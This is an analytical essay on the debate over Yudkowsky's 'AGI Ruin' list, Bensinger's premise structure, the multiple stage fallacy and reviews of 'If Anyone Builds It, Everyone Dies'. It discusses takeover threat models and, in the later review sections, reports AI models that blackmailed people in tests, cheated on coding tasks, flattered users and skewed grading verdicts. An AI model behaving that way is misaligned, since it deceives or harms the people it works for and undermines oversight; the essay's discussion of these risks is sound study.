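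Others kept their responses to themselves. The graduate student wrote down his disagreements with the List when it came out but kept them private. When he mentioned this under Christiano's post, Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" The student gave his reasons in order of importance. Turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work, he was afraid of looking like a self-important newcomer, and he expected someone better known to write a better reply. A less important reason was that the List had made him angry and he worried that it would show. Another commenter said they would never post their questions on LessWrong, and partly blamed Yudkowsky for the site's culture becoming more hostile.

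We can't tell from these reports which effect was more common. People who stop commenting rarely say so in the thread, so it probably understates the harm. But the student's main reason was unrelated to tone, and he might have stayed silent after a polite list too.

The tone also affects the evidence for some of the items. Yudkowsky treats other people's silence as a sign that they have nothing to offer, most openly in item 41. If his manner had already been keeping people quiet before 2022, their silence was weaker evidence than he thought. Yudkowsky worried about critics who hold back, and wrote that people who think they have solutions should talk. One commenter argued that people lose little by softening their tone but a great deal by no longer discussing certain subjects. Yudkowsky could have kept the claim that no existing plan works and left out the yelling.

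### Does the apology count against the piece?

Critics don't seem to have used Yudkowsky's apology for "a poorly organized list of individual rants" as an argument that the List is wrong. Only the summary *The Alignment Problem* seems to repeat the whole phrase, though three other responses use the word "rant" in some form. Mowshowitz called it "the definitive list of Eliezer Rants". Christiano wrote that its main contribution was to collect points that people had made before and rant about them. The commenter who thought that others had better things to do called item 41 a "side-rant" that went a bit too far.

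A researcher named Koen criticized the other half of the self-description, quoting the sentence about "true things". He objected that many of these things were "purely speculative claims about the probable nature of future AGI technology", and that they rested on Yudkowsky's informed guesses, which those of other experts contradicted. That sentence is a better target for criticism than the apology because it concerns whether the items are true.

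The poor order of the 43 items doesn't affect whether any of them is true. Yudkowsky's apology for it might still be indirect evidence against his case, since people with muddled arguments may find them harder to organize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors apologize for their organization in 30% of unsound cases and 20% of sound ones. A reader who was 50% confident that the case was unsound should then move to 60%. Yudkowsky's explanation makes the shift smaller, because readers would disagree about where he should start even if he were right about everything.

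Yudkowsky's apology for the poor organization doesn't excuse missing steps in the argument. He could fix some of the faults critics found by separating the two claims behind item 35 and marking item 12 as a foundation. But reorganizing the list wouldn't explain why developers will build AIs with dangerous goals, or why every version of a technique will fail when one version does. Those steps need their own arguments, and Christiano asked people who find Yudkowsky's position important to write the arguments down where others could criticize them.

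## Did putting the case in order settle the dispute?

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Mowshowitz had sorted the List into ten claims a year earlier, but that was an outsider's reconstruction. Chalmers and Yudkowsky discussed the request, and Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought they had partly talked past each other. Chalmers saw "lots of relevant considerations there but no clear central chain of reasoning" and kept asking how they fitted together, while Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of considerations. Chalmers eventually suggested a formulation himself.

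### Bensinger's five premises

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, took up the request in May 2023 with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. His argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. He counted such a system as "early" if someone builds it within five years of the technology's invention. He called premises 1 to 3 strong defaults, meaning they hold unless someone makes a breakthrough.

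| Premise | Claim, in brief | List items cited in support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instrumental pressures are hard to avert | An AGI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival as an end will want to kill everyone if it can | 8, 11, 23 |
| 2. Values are hard to load | Early AGIs won't value human survival as an end | 3, 5–7, 9, 10, 12–33 |
| 3. Early capabilities are high | Developers will scale early AGIs up until they understand their situation and could kill everyone | 1, 2, 4 |
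| 4. Conditional ruin | If premises 1–3 hold and breakthroughs are very unlikely, early AGI will very likely kill everyone | None |
| 5. Inadequacy | There will very likely be no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination before the invention of AGI | The List as a whole |

Bensinger concluded that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.

He split premises 1 to 3 into smaller claims and collected sources for each. He cited every item of the List from 1 to 33 and none from 34 to 43, which left out the miscellany and most of the complaints about the field. His sorting also shows that the List covers the argument unevenly. He cited 26 of those 33 items for one claim under premise 2, that developers will fail to give an early AGI even the limited goals it would need to do ambitious things safely. He cited no item for the claims that AGIs will pursue goals, that most goals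 give an AI a reason to kill humans, or that AIs won't share human values by default.

Those are the steps that commenters had found missing in 2022. Bensinger knew of no good source for MIRI's view that AGIs will pursue goals, so he sketched the case himself. He argued that scientific work is so hard that a mind must direct its thoughts strategically to do it, and that developers will struggle to keep such a mind from being strategic about the outside world too. Evolution didn't select human ancestors for doing science or having goals, but humans ended up with both. By "goals" he meant only that a system steers towards outcomes. It need not be conscious, have a single goal, or keep the same goals over time. This weak definition makes the claim easier to accept, but it makes the next claim harder to accept, because an AI whose goals shift or conflict has less reason to carry out a long plan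 against humanity.

Bensinger called the structure artificial because people who expect ruin formed that view by updating on many lines of evidence, not by deduction, and different evidence mattered most to different people. He offered the premises "just for the sake of organizing discussion", so that readers could say which one they wanted to examine. He also published without waiting for his colleagues to endorse the post, so Chalmers got one MIRI employee's version rather than an official one.

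The artificiality is most visible in premise 4, because a critic could grant three strong defaults and still deny that together they make ruin very likely. Bensinger replied that he could switch to a probabilistic argument, or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. Under that stipulation, the critic can doubt premises 1 to 3 instead. Premise 5 states that breakthroughs are very unlikely, which is stronger than Bensinger's own weak prediction that there would be none. He thought the conclusion required less, because a breakthrough might happen and still not be enough.

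Readers used the numbered premises to locate their disagreements. One thought premise 1 was overstated because an unaligned AGI would by default be indifferent to people, and would want to kill them only if it was confident it could replace everything human industry does for it. Another rejected the part of premise 3 about AI gaining a decisive technological lead, arguing that extra thinking yields diminishing returns when progress also depends on experiments. A third asked whether "par-human" meant one person or all of humanity, and why humans can't already perform a pivotal act if they count as STEM-level. Bensinger answered that the weakest STEM-level AGIs couldn't perform one either, but that he expected much stronger ones within a few years.

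Erhardt's own version has sixteen short lines and is about utility functions, which measure how much an AI prefers each possible outcome. Erhardt argued that most possible utility functions conflict with human values because resources are limited. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Erhardt argued that this is an unreliable way to give an AI a particular utility function, and concluded that the AI will most likely get a hostile one. The conclusion doesn't follow from unreliability alone, since a process can miss its exact target and still get much closer than a random draw would. Erhardt supported the claim of unreliability with an analogy to natural selection, and acknowledged that not all the arguments were deductively valid.

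### The multiple stage fallacy

Numbering the premises encourages readers to assign a probability to each and multiply. If each of five premises is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. A reader can therefore find every step plausible and still think the conclusion is probably false.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders distrust this procedure, largely because of an argument he made in 2016 in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He criticized the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

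Yudkowsky identified three errors that usually go into such estimates:

- People fail to update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.
- People leave out alternative routes, so they treat some stages as necessary when they aren't.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

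Several commenters under the post disliked the name because it lets people dismiss any estimate made in stages without finding a mistake in it. According to a comment quoted there, the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research program, used such estimates all the time.

The multiplication is correct, since for any three events, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The result is the probability of ruin only if each figure is conditional on the earlier stages and the stages cover every route to ruin. The probabilities of any other routes have to be added.

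The fallacy became a point of dispute in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five ways in which humanity might escape. Each probability below applies only if the ways listed above it have failed.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
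| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger considered a 2.6% risk of catastrophe appallingly high, but far below the authors' near-certainty. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate was an example of the multiple stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated the charge. He said he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

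Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but argued that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it so. He objected most to the blogger's remark about taking "the outside view on each step", which means falling back on general uncertainty instead of imagining the specific situation. He gave the example of someone who splits the next hundred years into single years and thinks a 99% chance of surviving AI sounds reasonable for each. That person ends up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The same method can produce a high or a low risk, depending on whether someone divides survival or ruin into stages.

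The two 70% figures lower the blogger's estimate the most, together cutting the risk to about an eleventh. They are also the most likely to change under proper conditioning. If ordinary training has failed to make superintelligence safe, alignment is probably harder than it looked, and better methods are less likely to succeed. If, to use invented numbers, this lowers the chance that better methods succeed from 70% to 30%, and the chance of a successful shutdown falls from 60% to 30%, the risk rises from 2.6% to 10.6%.

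Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out. People could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, a single hostile AI could threaten everyone even if most AIs were aligned, or humans could gradually lose power without a sudden takeover. The blogger had separately put the risk from misuse at about 8%, which brings his total to roughly 11% if the two risks don't overlap. Harms was right that the 2.6% covers only some of the danger, but neither correction brings the estimate close to the authors' confidence. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is, which can't be settled by naming a fallacy.

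### One book in order, and a supplement for objections

MIRI announced the book's publication on 16 September 2025, in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* Unlike the List, the book makes a continuous case, which S.K. summarized by chapter in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The book argues that humanity's power comes from intelligence (chapter 1), that people don't understand the minds of modern AIs well enough to explain what they do (2), and that machines can steer the world without any human-like parts (3). It then argues that an AI's goals match what training happened to reinforce, not what its developers intended (4), that those goals won't include human flourishing, which brings the AI into conflict with people (5), and that the AI would win (6). Chapters 7 to 9 tell a story about how that might happen, chapters 10 and 11 argue that alignment is far from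 solved, and the rest calls for international action.

Yudkowsky and Soares answered particular objections in an online supplement with a page for each chapter. *Resources for Introduction* explains that the book covers "the entire core argument" and that the supplement isn't meant to be read from end to end. Readers can look up their own question there, and submit it if it is missing. MIRI also tried not to repeat the book. *Resources for Chapter 1* has a short list of questions that the book itself answers, such as whether intelligence has a practical ceiling.

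This is a better solution to the problem Yudkowsky described in the preamble of *AGI Ruin*, that any order made some readers wait for the point they cared about. A reader who puts her hope in an international agreement still has to wait until the book's last chapters. But she can go straight to the supplement, and her question doesn't interrupt the argument for other readers.

The book's readers may never see material that critics consider essential. The supplement contains the longest list of real AI misbehavior offered in support of the book's main claim, and the authors' answer to people who expect AI to improve slowly.

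### What reviewers still wanted

In November 2025, the founders of the AI company Mechanize replied to critics who say their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to" and called the book the closest thing to a canonical case. Bensinger had published his premises more than two years earlier, but his post had not become the standard statement.

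Barnett and colleagues still complained about structure, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises", but most of their criticism was about evidence. They found that the book's chapter on why training produces the wrong goals contained about 800 words of dialogue between fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research. The supplement does list real cases, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. Yudkowsky and Soares took these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that these behaviors are all recognizably human.

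They also attacked the comparison with evolution that Erhardt's version had relied on. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly, so they expected a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get. A commenter under a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that developers make those adjustments with a simple measure of error and a standard update rule, which would easily fit into DNA. The reply is a good one, because being able to change every parameter doesn't help developers choose a motive if they don't know which parameters produce it. But it only weakens the case for expecting good goals, and doesn't establish that the goals will be lethal.

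Barnett and colleagues' broadest charge was that the theory can't be tested, because its authors explain away the friendly behavior of present AIs. S.K. answered that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI would gain nothing by trying. This explains why people haven't caught AIs trying, but it also means that people can learn little from good behavior today, which was Barnett and colleagues' complaint. Another commenter on the essay argued that logical arguments count as evidence too, especially about dangers that may appear only in very capable systems. A third thought critics should gather the best version of the argument from several texts. Someone else objected that reviewers could reasonably take the authors' newest and most careful statement as their best.

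Other reviewers thought the ordered version still had gaps in its reasoning. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, called the book significantly less coherent than the authors' earlier writings and advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. She argued that the case depends on AI advancing very suddenly, since otherwise people would get more than one chance to align it. She said the book barely introduces this premise. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on it. Harms defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, and Collier conceded in a comment that she had described the premise in too extreme a form. She still held that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems.

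Collier also noticed that the book expects strange goals partly because developers "grow" AIs instead of designing them by hand. But in 2006 Yudkowsky had expected strange goals from hand-designed AIs too. If he would reach the same conclusion in both cases, how people build AIs can't be the main reason for it.

The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* was sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but objected that the book often leaves out the condition about techniques. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. In a note on the reposted review, its author mentioned a later Anthropic experiment that might be a sign of AIs coming to want things. Models grading transcripts gave favorable verdicts about 74% of the time when told that an unfavorable verdict would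 get the transcript's author punished, and 3% of the time when told that a favorable one would. The models seem to have been acting on a preference, though wanting to spare someone punishment is a familiar human preference.

Reviewers disagreed about how clear the book was. Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, called it the best long explanation of why everyone would die, although he would add "probably". *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* says the book mostly supplies what had been missing, a simple, clear version of a case that Yudkowsky had scattered across more than a million words. Brobin (2026), in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had hoped to learn how modern AI works and why current safety methods are likely to fail, but found the book vague and its argument "completely abstract". The book has not entirely replaced the List. *How Hard a Problem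 is Alignment?*, written in 2026, uses the List as the baseline for a detailed survey of how far alignment research has come since 2022.

Christiano had complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky's confidence went far beyond his arguments, and putting the case in order did not fix that. Harms wrote that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error, because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone extremely confident. He said the authors' pessimism came from years of looking for solutions and failing to find them. Bensinger had quoted Soares giving much the same explanation, that alignment looks hard mainly because that "has been my experience from actually working on these problems". Years of failed attempts are evidence, but readers can't check them by examining premises, and other researchers who have spent years on alignment are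 less pessimistic.
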